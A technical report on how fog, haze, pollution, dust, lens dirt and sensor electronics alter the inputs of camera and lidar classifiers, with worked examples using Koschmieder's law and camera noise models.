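# Fog, pollution and sensor error as relative noise in classifier inputs

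## Where noise enters a classifier's input

A classifier is a program that assigns a list of numbers to one of a fixed set of classes. The numbers may be the pixel values of a photograph, the output of a gas sensor or the results of a blood test, and the classes may be types of traffic sign, or simply "healthy" and "ill". Most classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which have many parameters that a training procedure adjusts using labelled examples. Once a classifier is in use, the conditions of measurement and the sensor itself can alter its inputs. Fog washes out a photograph, a camera's electronics add a little random variation to each pixel, and an ageing sensor reads slightly high. Researchers call these changes noise, often state their size as a percentage of the reading, and ask whether they can change the class that the network assigns.

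The answer matters most when a machine acts on that class. Engineers call a system cyber-physical when its software senses and acts on physical processes. The glossary entry *cyber-physical systems CPS*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components" and lists health care, traffic management and energy supply among the uses. In a car that brakes for stop signs, the braking software often has no second source to check the label against, so the car acts wrongly when the label is wrong.

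### From the scene to the label

When a car's camera photographs a stop sign forty metres away, some of the sunlight hitting a small patch of red on the sign reflects towards the car and passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens to a few pixels of the sensor. The sensor turns the light into electric charge, and a converter turns the charge into a whole number. A processor then corrects the colours and compresses the file, and software rescales the result before it enters the network.

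In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues modelled much the same chain as a flow of information from light sources, through a medium and past objects, to an observer (optics, then electronics) and finally an algorithm. Information can be lost or distorted at every transition. They applied a safety procedure with roots in the chemical industry, using guide words to note what could be more, less, absent or other than expected at each point in the chain. Combining 52 parameters across seven locations with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, from which the team drew 947 distinct entries. Many concern the arrangement of the scene, such as one object hiding another. This report uses "noise" more narrowly, to mean that the sign is still in view but the numbers that describe it have changed.

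Before the light reaches any instrument, droplets, smoke and dust in the air scatter part of it out of its path and scatter other light into that path, so the red patch appears fainter and paler. Dirt or a scratch on the lens has a similar effect on part of the image, and a curved windscreen shifts where the light lands.

The sensor's reading depends on the camera's settings as well as on the light. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes three of these settings. A higher ISO (the sensor's sensitivity) brightens the image but can add random variation, a slower shutter lets in more light but adds motion blur, and a wider aperture brightens the image but keeps less of the scene in focus. Most cameras choose these settings automatically to produce images that please people. The reading for the red patch can therefore change from one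 frame to the next when a bright cloud enters the picture and the camera cuts its exposure, even though the sign, the air and the sensor have not changed.

The converter then rounds the signal to one of 256 levels if it has 8 bits, so it can be off by half a level, and anything brighter than the top level comes out as 255. Colour and lens correction, smoothing and compression follow. These steps can improve an image, but Baek and colleagues point out that the sensor's electrical signal limits what they can achieve. Most robustness benchmarks skip the earlier stages and alter finished image files. Baek and colleagues instead displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them under varied lamps and camera settings, taking 202,000 shots in all. A screen gives off its own light, unlike most objects on a road. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the successor dataset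 as using printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

The later stages can change a classifier's output on their own. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a closed, curtained room, photographed the same pictures of bottles and bags with each phone, and ran one network on the photos. Accuracy differed little between phones, ranging from 59% to 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the images, the network gave the right class for at least one phone's photo and a clearly wrong one for another's.

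They then tested individual stages separately. Saving the same raw photos as JPEG files at three quality settings changed accuracy by half a percentage point and made 7.6% of the images unstable in this sense. Converting the raw files with two different programs, as stand-ins for two phones' image processors, made about 14% unstable. The team found no sign that the phones' chips or operating systems contributed much. The network was a small one from 2018 and the test had only five classes, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. In current systems too, however, average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

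The last step before the network is normalisation, which usually means subtracting the training data's mean from each reading and dividing by its standard deviation. The network then computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If "stop sign" scores 4.1 and "speed limit" 3.9, the label is "stop sign", but a change in the input that lowers the first score and raises the second by a little over 0.1 each reverses it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. An input's margin is its distance from that boundary, which determines how much noise it can take before its label changes.

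### Absolute and relative change

The size of a change can be absolute or relative. If a pixel's value rises by 10 units, the absolute change is 10 whatever the starting value, but the relative change is 5% if the value started at 200 and 50% if it started at 20.

Instrument error can be additive or multiplicative. Drift in an instrument's zero point shifts every reading by the same amount, while drift in an amplifier's gain causes an error proportional to the reading. Windmill's *Drift and When to Recalibrate Measurement Devices*, a supplier's guide, gives the example of a 0.05% gain drift, which causes a 0.05% error in the measurement.

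Normalisation changes the relative size of noise. Suppose the training mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 60. A raw reading of 200 becomes 1.33 and one of 210 becomes 1.50, so a 5% change before normalisation is a 12.5% change after it. A raw reading of 120 becomes zero, so percentage noise applied after normalisation would leave it unchanged. Relative noise therefore has to be defined at a specific stage of processing, and the term refers to a percentage of the raw reading, before normalisation.

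### Random error, systematic error and a changed scene

Measurement specialists distinguish several things that the literature on classifiers tends to conflate. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that "varies in an unpredictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. People generally assume that it averages to zero. Cidon and colleagues describe an example in which a phone that nobody touched took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart. The photos looked identical, but the network labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

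The JCGM vocabulary defines systematic error as error that stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably. A thermometer that always reads half a degree high has a bias of half a degree, and anyone who knows this can subtract it. The vocabulary also covers a gradual version, *instrumental drift*, in which the indication changes because the instrument is changing.

Fog changes the light that reaches the lens. If it halves the light from a sign, a good camera records half the light, and its reading is correct. JCGM's definition of drift explicitly excludes changes in the quantity being measured, so fog that thickens over a morning is not drift, even though the recorded values may change just as gradually. Fog counts as an error only if the camera is supposed to measure the sign as it would appear in clear air. Classifier researchers usually assume this, mostly without saying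 so.

A formula in *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) keeps the two apart. With $s$ for the scene, $\theta$ for the sensor's settings and $y$ for the reading, it is

$$y = h(s, \theta) + \nu$$

where $\nu$ is measurement noise and $h$ describes how the sensor turns a scene into a reading. Weather and lighting act on $h$. Random variation in the electronics belongs in $\nu$.

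Fog, pollution and sensor error are all called noise partly because the term was already broad in other fields. In the theory of communication, which Zendel and colleagues draw on for their model, noise is whatever joins the message between sender and receiver. Quality engineers use "noise factor" just as broadly. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sort the noise factors of a car's camera into five groups: differences between manufactured pieces, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems. Their table lists 22 factors, including scratched lenses, ageing electronics, low light and malicious attacks. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) cites research that models perceptual factors, which include glare and low light, as observation noise whose spread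 varies with conditions. The shared term also suits classifiers, because all of these reach the network as numbers that differ from those a clean measurement would have given, and the input has no separate field for the cause.

Random error, bias and fog are all loosely called noise, but the same remedies don't work on all of them. Averaging several frames reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. Calibration removes a known bias. Neither helps against fog, because the instrument is already working correctly.

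It also hides a difference in how to measure the problem. According to the University of Tartu's teaching material on measurement, estimating random effects takes only repeated measurements, whereas estimating systematic effects takes a reference value. A laboratory can estimate a camera's random variation by photographing one wall a hundred times, but to measure what fog did to a picture, it needs a picture of the same scene in clear air. The material adds that effects which are systematic within a day can become random in the long term. Fog, for example, is much the same for every frame of one short drive but varies over a year of driving, so a figure for "noise" is hard to interpret without the period it covers.

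### Fog and pollution as a reliability problem

Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, count fog and dirty air among the causes of misclassification. They were not the first to do so: their work is a survey of what can go wrong with machine learning in cyber-physical systems, and it cites earlier papers on environmental noise. The survey divides robustness into security, where there is an attacker, and reliability, where there is none. Under reliability, next to faults in chips and memory, it places environmental noise, abbreviated EN, and states the failure as

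$$f(x) \neq f(x + EN)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $x$ the clean input. The examples are fog or pollution in the atmosphere, which Shafique and colleagues describe as having a blurring effect, and variation in how sensors acquire data, such as a change in brightness, contrast or camera angle. Inputs close to the boundaries between classes are the vulnerable ones, they argue, since a slight change can carry them across with no attacker involved. They blame the network's failure to generalise to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

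The survey poses the problem this way but offers no measurements to support it. It gives neither the size of EN in a given fog nor the number of real inputs close enough to a boundary to be at risk. The plus sign is also somewhat suspect. The formula can always be made to fit, because any altered input equals the original plus some difference, but with fog that difference depends on the scene and on each object's distance. The explanation based on poor generalisation also seems to merge two problems, since even a classifier that generalises very well has a boundary, and some inputs will always fall near it.

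Cidon and colleagues' comparison of phones provides some evidence on the claim about boundaries. For most images whose classification differed between phones, the network had about the same low confidence in its right answers as in its wrong ones, as one would expect of inputs near a boundary. But for a noticeable group, the network was very confident on one phone's photo and unsure on another's, so closeness to the boundary, at least as measured by confidence, does not account for all the flips.

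### Unintended noise and chosen perturbations

Shafique and colleagues also wrote that environmental noise affects devices in a similar way to adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, someone uses knowledge of the network to find a small change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that alters the output. Both can cause a wrong label on an input that looks fine, but the comparison is much weaker for the size of change required. An attacker searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, while a change caused by weather is not chosen this way and so generally has to be larger to alter the label.

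*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, where the boundary is not too curved, the amount of random noise needed to change the class grows as $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary, with $d$ the number of values in the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528 and its square root is about 388, so random noise has to be hundreds of times larger overall than the smallest perturbation that would change the class. This margin is reassuring only for noise that is random in the theorem's sense, which fog is not, because it lightens thousands of pixels together. Fog falls somewhere between random noise and a deliberately chosen perturbation, and the theorem alone does not show where.

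The two cases also call for different evidence. When there is an attacker, it is enough to show that a harmful change exists within reach, because the attacker will look for it. For unintended noise, the evidence must also show whether any real fog or sensor produces such a change, and how often. This requires comparing the size of the changes that air and instruments cause with the size of change needed to alter the output.

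## How fog, haze, pollution and dust change a measurement

Meteorologists have had a formula for how haze changes an object's appearance for about a century. Computer-vision researchers now use it to add artificial fog to clear photographs. The formula calculates the size of the change directly from the thickness of the haze, the distance to each object and the brightness of the surrounding light.

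### Light lost and light added

The extinction coefficient, β, is the rate per metre at which particles in the air scatter or absorb the light travelling from an object to the camera, so a thin slab of air of thickness $dz$ removes the fraction $\beta\,dz$ of the beam. The daylight that the same particles scatter into the line of sight is called airlight. If it is equally bright all along the path, the slab adds $\beta B\,dz$, where $B$ is the brightness of the airlight. The brightness $L$ of the beam therefore changes by

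$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -\beta L + \beta B$$

With $J$ for the light that leaves the object and $z$ for the distance to the camera, the solution for the observed light $I$ is

$$I = J\,t + B\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta z}$$

The transmission $t$ is 1 at the lens and approaches 0 far away. The camera records a weighted average of the object and the airlight, so a very distant object looks as bright as the haze at the horizon, whatever its own colour. Most papers call this relation Koschmieder's law, and many write $A$ where this report writes $B$.

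β and z enter the formula only as the product βz, so an object 50 m away in thin haze is obscured as much as one 5 m away in fog ten times as thick. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added fog to ordinary photographs using distances estimated by a network. If all the estimates were twice the true distances, the pictures would still be physically consistent, but they would show fog with half the stated visibility.

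β itself is the extinction of one droplet multiplied by the number of droplets in a cubic metre, which is how *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) obtains it for simulated fog. A droplet much wider than the wavelength of light removes light over about twice its own cross-section. A hundred droplets in each cubic centimetre, each 10 micrometres across, therefore give a β of about 0.016 per metre.

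The formula is exact only for even haze in even light. *PhysDNet* (2026), which describes a network that removes haze from images, notes that real fog departs from the formula partly because airlight varies across the scene and light scatters more than once. At night, street lamps and headlights supply the airlight, so $B$ can vary greatly across a picture. Fog is also patchy, so βz has to be replaced by the sum of β over every metre of the path, and two objects at the same distance can have different transmissions.

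The formula also leaves out blur, so an edge loses contrast but stays sharp. Shafique and colleagues' survey, however, described fog and pollution as blurring an image. Thick fog does blur an image a little, because light scattered through a small angle can still reach the lens from slightly the wrong direction.

### One fog, two visibilities

Few weather stations publish β. They publish visibility, which follows from the same formula. A black object has $J = 0$, so its observed brightness is $B(1-t)$, and its contrast with a horizon of brightness $B$ is

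$$\frac{B - B(1-t)}{B} = t$$

The contrast of a black object equals the transmission. Visibility $V$ is the distance at which that contrast falls to a threshold, and two thresholds are in common use:

$$V_{2\%} = \frac{\ln 50}{\beta} = \frac{3.912}{\beta}, \qquad V_{5\%} = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} = \frac{2.996}{\beta}$$

Visibility calculated with a 2% contrast threshold is 31% larger than with a 5% threshold for the same air. Fauzan and Surya use 2%. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) use 5% in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes, and give visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 m for β of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre. With the 2% threshold, visibility in their densest fog would be 65 m.

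The two constants are easy to mix up. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, estimated β at 0.21 to 0.22 per metre in heavy fog on a test track in Korea and converted it into a visibility of 17 to 19 m. The paper gives 3.912 as the constant for a 5% threshold, but 3.912 is the constant for 2%. With the correct constant for 5%, the visibility would be about 14 m. This error is larger than many of the sensor errors that engineers worry about, and a reader who sees only the visibility in metres cannot detect it.

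Officially, fog begins when visibility drops below 1 km. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) combines that limit with the 5% threshold to get a minimum β of about 0.003 per metre. The 2% threshold would give 0.0039 per metre.

### A thin haze, worked through

Suppose visibility is 1,860 m by the 2% definition, which is haze and not yet fog. Then β is 0.0021 per metre, and 90% of the light from an object 50 m away gets through. Let $B$ be 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the brightest value the camera can record. Fauzan and Surya use that value for their fog, though it is a convention and real airlight varies with the sun and sky. The formula then gives:

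| Object's own brightness | Observed brightness | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | +150% |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | +70% |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | +30% |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | +10% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | −2% |

Someone looking at the picture would see a faint veil. Yet a dark tyre or a black letter on a sign may read 70% too high, while a pale wall at the same distance doesn't change at all. Rearranging the formula shows why:

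$$\frac{I - J}{J} = (1-t)\left(\frac{B}{J} - 1\right)$$

The first factor is the share of the light that the haze has replaced, here 10%. The second is large for dark surfaces and zero for a surface as bright as the airlight. So the haze doesn't change every measurement by the same percentage, even when all the objects are at the same distance.

These numbers are for linear light, where doubling the light doubles the value. Ordinary image files store values on a curve that gives dark tones more of the available range. On the usual curve, sRGB, the dark surface's stored value rises from about 89 to 115 out of 255, so a 70% change in the light becomes a 29% change in the stored pixel. Fauzan and Surya convert their images to linear light before adding fog, then convert them back. Applying the formula directly to stored pixels would produce a physically wrong picture.

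The error also grows with distance. In the same haze, the dark surface reads 15% too high at 10 m, 133% too high at 100 m and 240% too high at 200 m. If the air stays the same, the error in a car's picture of a sign therefore shrinks as the car approaches it.

Haze also brightens every surface darker than the airlight and multiplies the difference between two surfaces at the same distance by $t$. In the example, surfaces of 0.10 and 0.80 differ by 0.70 in clear air and by 0.63 in haze. Averaging cannot restore the lost contrast. Software can reverse the formula if $t$ and $B$ are known, but dividing by $t$ also amplifies the camera's random variation.

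Some artificial fog does not depend on the real distance to objects. Fauzan and Surya point out that the fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of deliberately corrupted photographs, does not vary with depth. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added fog to drone footage using an invented depth map, which they acknowledge is not physical. It makes the fog thickest at the centre of the frame. They also set the airlight to 0.5, so their fog darkens every surface brighter than that, whereas an airlight of 0.8 would brighten many of the same surfaces.

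### Polluted air, smoke and dust

Polluted air follows the same law with a different β. Since monitoring stations report the mass of particles, the convenient form is

$$\beta = c \, k$$

where $c$ is the concentration in grams per cubic metre and $k$ is the mass extinction efficiency, the area of beam in square metres that one gram of particles blocks. $k$ depends on what the particles are made of, how large they are and how much water they hold. Suppose it is 4 square metres per gram, an assumed round number for fine particles, and that the air holds 100 micrograms per cubic metre, which would count as bad air in most cities. Then β is 0.0004 per metre and visibility is just under 10 km.

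Calculating transmission from visibility avoids having to guess $k$. With a visibility of 10 km, transmission over 50 m is 0.98. A surface of 0.40 reads 2% too high, and the dark surface of 0.10 reads 14% too high, or about 95 instead of 89 in the stored image. A driver wouldn't notice either error. Ordinary urban pollution at this distance seems unlikely to change a label unless the object is dark and the input was already close to a decision boundary. The errors would be much larger at 500 m, where transmission falls to 0.82, but few road signs have to be read at that distance.

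Fog is much worse mainly because it contains far more material. The hundred 10-micrometre droplets per cubic centimetre in the example contain about 0.05 grams of water per cubic metre, about 500 times the mass of particles in the polluted air.

According to *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*, fog needs dust or pollution in the air, because water vapour condenses around the small solid particles to form droplets of 1 to 20 micrometres. Well before fog forms, many particles take up water and swell. The same dry mass of pollution can therefore dim a view more in humid air than in dry air, so a pollution reading without the humidity is a poor guide to β.

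Pollution differs from fog in colour as well. Fog droplets are much wider than the wavelength of visible light, so they remove red, green and blue about equally, and Fauzan and Surya give all three the same β. Fine particles remove more blue than red. *Demonstration of measuring sea fog with an SNSPD-based Lidar system* uses an empirical formula for this:

$$\beta(\lambda) = \frac{3.91}{V}\left(\frac{0.55}{\lambda}\right)^{q}$$

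Here λ is the wavelength in micrometres, and $q$ was 1.3 on the day of the experiment, when visibility was 35 km. With that exponent, β is about 60% higher for blue light at 0.45 micrometres than for red light at 0.65. If the exponent also holds at a visibility of 10 km, and the airlight is a neutral 0.8, a dark grey surface 50 m away reads 18% too high in blue and 11% too high in red. The haze gives the surface a slight blue tint, which a single percentage for all three colours would not capture.

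Smoke and dust storms are thicker. The table applies the formula to the dark surface at 50 m for a range of visibilities, using the 2% definition and an airlight of 0.8. The values are calculated, not measured in the field.

| Visibility | Transmission over 50 m | Reading for a surface of 0.10 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.98 | 0.114 | +14% |
| 1,860 m | 0.90 | 0.17 | +70% |
| 1 km | 0.82 | 0.22 | +124% |
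| 200 m | 0.38 | 0.54 | +437% |
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.79 | +686% |

Meteorologists generally call blowing dust a dust storm when it cuts visibility below 1 km, which is also the threshold for fog (the third row). The difference is again in colour, because mineral dust gives a yellow or brown airlight. If $B$ were 0.7 in red and 0.4 in blue (values picked for illustration), the dark grey surface in the 1 km row would read 0.21 in red and 0.15 in blue.

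Sooty smoke absorbs light as well as scattering it, which makes the airlight darker. With $B$ at 0.3 and $t$ at 0.9, a surface value of 0.80 drops to 0.75, while a value of 0.10 rises only to 0.12. Smoke near a road also tends to come in plumes. A plume 5 m thick with a β of 0.1 per metre transmits 61% of the light from anything behind it, whether the object is 10 m or 100 m away. The change therefore grows with distance in air that is hazy throughout, but not behind a single plume.

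### Dirt and water on the lens

A speck of dirt on a lens is too close for the camera to focus on. It blocks or redirects part of the light entering the lens, which dims or smears a soft-edged patch of the picture. A simple description is

$$I = aJ + c$$

where $a$ is the share of the light that gets past the dirt and $c$ is stray light that the dirt scatters in, for instance from a low sun. This has the same form as the haze formula, but $a$ and $c$ depend on the position in the image and have nothing to do with the distance of the object.

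A smear with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.08$ has the same effect as the haze in the worked example has on an object 50 m away, raising a dark surface from 0.10 to 0.17. The smear does the same to a dark surface 10 m away, which the haze would raise only to 0.115. Software that uses distance to correct for haze would therefore correct a smear wrongly. On a moving car, the smear stays on the same pixels while the scene goes past, so engineers can detect it. Water drops are harder to describe because each one acts as a small lens and can put part of the scene in the wrong place.

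Laser sensors have the same difficulty. A lidar measures distance by sending out light pulses and timing their reflections, so each pulse crosses the sensor's cover twice, going out and coming back. *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors* gives the absorption of water as 0.075 per centimetre for light of 905 nanometres and 10.8 per centimetre for 1,550 nanometres, the two wavelengths that car lidars commonly use. At those rates, a film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick on the cover would absorb about 0.15% of a 905-nanometre pulse over both crossings, and about 19% of a 1,550-nanometre pulse. The real loss would be greater, since drops also bend light out of the beam.

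Good measurements of how water on a lidar's cover affects its readings are scarce. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) ran three lidars outdoors for six months under a small roof meant to keep water off the covers, because none of their instruments could measure the water's contribution. They warn that strong wind may still have blown rain or snow onto the sensors.

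### Lidar in fog

Since a lidar's light crosses the fog twice, the power returning from an object at range $R$ falls by

$$e^{-2\beta R}$$

in addition to the loss that distance causes in clear air. With a visibility of 200 m by the 2% definition and an object 50 m away, one-way transmission is about 0.38 and two-way transmission about 0.14. If the same "200 m" came from a source that uses the 5% threshold, two-way transmission would be 0.22. The choice of definition alone changes the expected signal by more than half.

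Loss of signal makes objects disappear. Fog can also make objects appear, because droplets near the sensor reflect some of each pulse straight back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, write the returning signal as the sum of two echoes:

$$P_{\text{fog}}(R) = e^{-2\beta R_0}\,P_{\text{clear}}(R) + P_{\text{soft}}(R)$$

The first term is the echo from a solid object at distance $R_0$, weakened by the fog. The second is the echo from the fog itself, which is spread over distance and peaks close to the sensor. This echo is weak right at the sensor, because the detector's field of view does not yet overlap the laser beam, and weak far away because of distance and extinction. Many lidars report only the strongest echo of each pulse. When the fog's peak is higher than the object's, the sensor reports a point in empty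 air and misses the object. Hahner and colleagues plot a case in which this happens to an object only 30 m away.

Their model explains a pattern in real scans from foggy roads. In one scene, a hill rose to the left of the road and open ground lay beyond the guardrail on the right. False points filled the right side, but there were almost none on the left, because the hill's echo was stronger than the fog's. They add that exhaust smoke causes similar false points.

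For a classifier, a false return is a very different kind of error from a haze veil. If a point 50 m away moves to 5 m, its distance has changed by −90%. Thinner fog would not reduce that shift to 2%, because the sensor records either the fog's echo or the object's.

Hahner and colleagues tuned parts of their simulation to look realistic. They multiply each false distance by a random factor between one half and two, because otherwise all the false points would lie on a circle around the car, and they chose the reflectivity of solid objects to match the intensities in real foggy scans. They also calculate the strength of the fog's echo from visibility alone. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) casts doubt on that method. It calculated backscatter from droplet sizes instead and got more false points in moderate and strong fog of the kind that forms when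 moist air drifts over a cold surface. In moderate fog, the two methods had comparable effects on object detection. These results are also simulated, but they give a physical reason why two fogs with the same visibility could produce different numbers of false points.

Measurements in real weather show that the choice of sensor matters at least as much. Linnhoff and colleagues set up three lidars on an airfield in Darmstadt, beside an instrument that recorded visibility every minute, and counted false points, which are returns from air that should have been empty. One lidar began to report false points when visibility fell below 2,500 m, which is still too clear to count as fog. Another began below 800 m, and the third reported almost none at any visibility they recorded. In all but the thickest fog, 95% of the second sensor's false points lay between 20 and 50 cm from it, while most of the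 first sensor's lay between 3 and 10 m away. All three were exposed to the same fog, so the differences must come from their optics and signal processing, and manufacturers mostly don't disclose the details of either.

One of their results doesn't fit the simple formula well. The chance of detecting painted boards 50 to 66 m away dropped rapidly at a visibility of around 2,000 m, even though about 80% of the light should still have made the return trip. Perhaps the boards' echoes were already close to the weakest the sensors could detect, so a small loss was enough to make them undetectable. Moisture on the covers might also have contributed.

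In thick fog, the raw lidar signal often still contains an object's echo, but the sensor discards it. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, built a lidar that saves the whole returning signal. They parked cars 10 to 20 m from it in an outdoor car park and used a fog machine to put patches of fog between them. They graded each recording by how much of the cars' clear-air echo remained. Where at least 70% remained, the car's echo was among the three strongest peaks for 87.1% of the rays that should have hit it. Where 40% to 70% remained, the figure was 65.8%, and below 40% it was 34.9%. In that last group, the car's echo was the strongest peak for only 11.6% of rays, so a lidar that reports only the strongest echo from each pulse would have missed the car on nearly nine tenths of them.

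In uniform fog, a two-way loss of 60% at 15 m would require a β of about 0.03 per metre, or a visibility of about 130 m by the 2% definition, which drivers do encounter. The comparison is rough because the machine's fog was concentrated in front of the cars and varied from ray to ray, and Ikeda and colleagues have not yet tested natural fog or more distant objects.

Lee uses the false returns to estimate β. The fog's echo should weaken with distance at a rate set by β, so a line fitted to the logarithm of its intensity has a slope of −2β. On a public dataset of foggy drives, Lee's estimates correlated at 0.78 with readings from a separate optical instrument. However, Lee leaves out the factor of $1/R^2$ in Hahner and colleagues' formula for the echo, which is defensible only if the sensor has already corrected its intensities for distance. From 0.5 to 3 m, the range Lee uses, that factor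 falls 36-fold, while extinction at a β of 0.21 reduces the echo less than threefold. In the frame that Lee presents as typical, the fitted line accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the data.

Longer wavelengths get through fog more easily. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) describes a lidar at 3.56 micrometres that still detected its target in a fog chamber when the mist let through only a hundred-thousandth of the light from a test laser at 1.06 micrometres. That lidar was a laboratory instrument, but car radar is already in production and has a far larger advantage in fog. At 77 gigahertz its waves are about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the width of fog droplets, which Panwar and colleagues put at 1 to 40 micrometres. Particles that much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the signal, so Panwar and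 colleagues did not add fog to the radar data in their simulated scenes. However, radar resolves much less detail than a camera and cannot read what is printed on a sign.

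## How sensors and their electronics add noise

Air changes light before it reaches a camera, and the camera adds its own errors, even on a clear day. Most of these errors are larger relative to a weak signal than to a strong one. In a single exposure, a camera's random error can be 1% of the signal on a white wall and over 40% in a deep shadow beside it.

### From photons to a number

When a photon hits a pixel, the silicon may absorb it and release an electron, which the pixel stores until the exposure ends. If the silicon converts 60% of photons, 1,000 photons give about 600 electrons. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures to the same steady light usually give different counts. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. This variation, called shot noise, comes from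 the light itself. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2020) notes that even a perfect sensor would have it.

Warm silicon also releases electrons without any light, at a rate called the dark current. At an assumed rate of five electrons per second, a pixel collects an average of 0.15 electrons in a 30-millisecond video frame, but 50 in a ten-second night exposure. The camera can subtract the average of 50, but not the random variation of about 7 electrons around it. According to the European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras (EMVA, 2021), dark current rises roughly exponentially with temperature, although many modern sensors no longer follow a simple exponential.

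When the exposure ends, circuits in the sensor turn the stored charge into a voltage and amplify it. These circuits add read noise, which is the same size however much light the sensor received. An analog-to-digital converter then rounds the voltage to the nearest step, which adds an error with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, of a step.

Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, simulate eight separate noise sources, several of them inside the circuits of a single pixel. The EMVA standard treats the electronics as a black box and needs only three terms for the random part. Because the three are independent, their variances add:

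$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2\,(N + r^2) + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

Here $\sigma_y$ is the noise in the number that the camera reports, $K$ is the gain in digital steps per electron, and $r$ is the read noise in electrons, including any noise from dark current. With fine steps the last term hardly matters. The variance in electrons is then $N + r^2$, and the relative noise is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N + r^2}}{N}$$

For a read noise of 3 electrons this gives:

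| Mean signal (electrons) | Standard deviation (electrons) | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 10.4 | 10% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 44% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 100% |

In bright light, shot noise dominates, and quadrupling the light halves the relative noise. Below about nine electrons, where $N$ is less than $r^2$, read noise dominates, and the relative noise roughly doubles each time the light halves. The last row shows the point where noise equals signal, which EMVA defines as the weakest exposure a camera can detect.

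Raising the ISO, as cameras do in dim light, amplifies the collected electrons and their random variation by the same factor, so the shot noise percentage stays the same. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) separates the noise that enters before the amplifier from the noise that enters after it. Raising the ISO can slightly reduce the overall relative noise, because it makes the signal stronger compared with the noise that enters after the amplifier. Photographs at high ISO look noisy mainly because photographers use high ISO when there are few photons.

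Coarse rounding can add significant noise. If the largest signal is 10,000 electrons, a 12-bit converter has steps of 2.4 electrons, and its rounding noise of 0.7 electrons is negligible next to a read noise of 3 electrons. An 8-bit converter with equal steps has steps of 39 electrons. This raises the relative noise of a 100-electron signal from 10% to 15%, and a pixel with 10 electrons is recorded as zero.

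Spacing the steps more closely at dark intensities avoids much of this loss. In *RAWDET-7*, Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) passed unprocessed camera images through a logarithmic or learned curve, then reduced them to as few as 4 bits, or 16 levels. Object detectors trained on these images could match or beat detectors trained on ordinary 8-bit photographs. Because the detectors were trained on coarse images, the result is little evidence of how a network would perform if it first received such images after deployment.

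### Errors that stay when the frames are averaged

Averaging a hundred frames reduces the random variation described above tenfold but leaves differences between pixels unchanged. Some pixels turn the same light into a slightly larger number than their neighbours, and some start from a slightly higher value in the dark. Engineers often call these differences fixed pattern noise. EMVA considers that name misleading, because noise varies over time and these differences don't, and prefers "nonuniformity". In measurement terms, they are systematic errors, one for each pixel.

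With $p$ for the spread of gain between pixels, as a fraction, and $d$ for the spread of their dark values in electrons, the relative noise across a picture becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{N + r^2 + d^2 + p^2N^2}}{N}$$

For large $N$, the relative noise approaches $p$, the variation between pixels, so more light stops reducing it. This variation is the only part of a camera's error that is a fixed percentage of the reading, and EMVA gives 0.3% to 1% as typical. If $p$ is 1%, a signal of 40,000 electrons has 0.5% shot noise but 1.1% total noise.

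Other errors affect many pixels together. The pixels in each row of a sensor can share a small random offset, which appears as faint horizontal stripes in dark pictures. Wei and colleagues measured these offsets by taking pictures in a dark room with the lens capped. They also found that read noise has more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. For a read noise of 3 electrons, a Gaussian would put only about one pixel in 16,000 more than 12 electrons from the mean. A distribution with heavier tails fitted the data from two cameras better, and the heaviness of the tails differed between the cameras.

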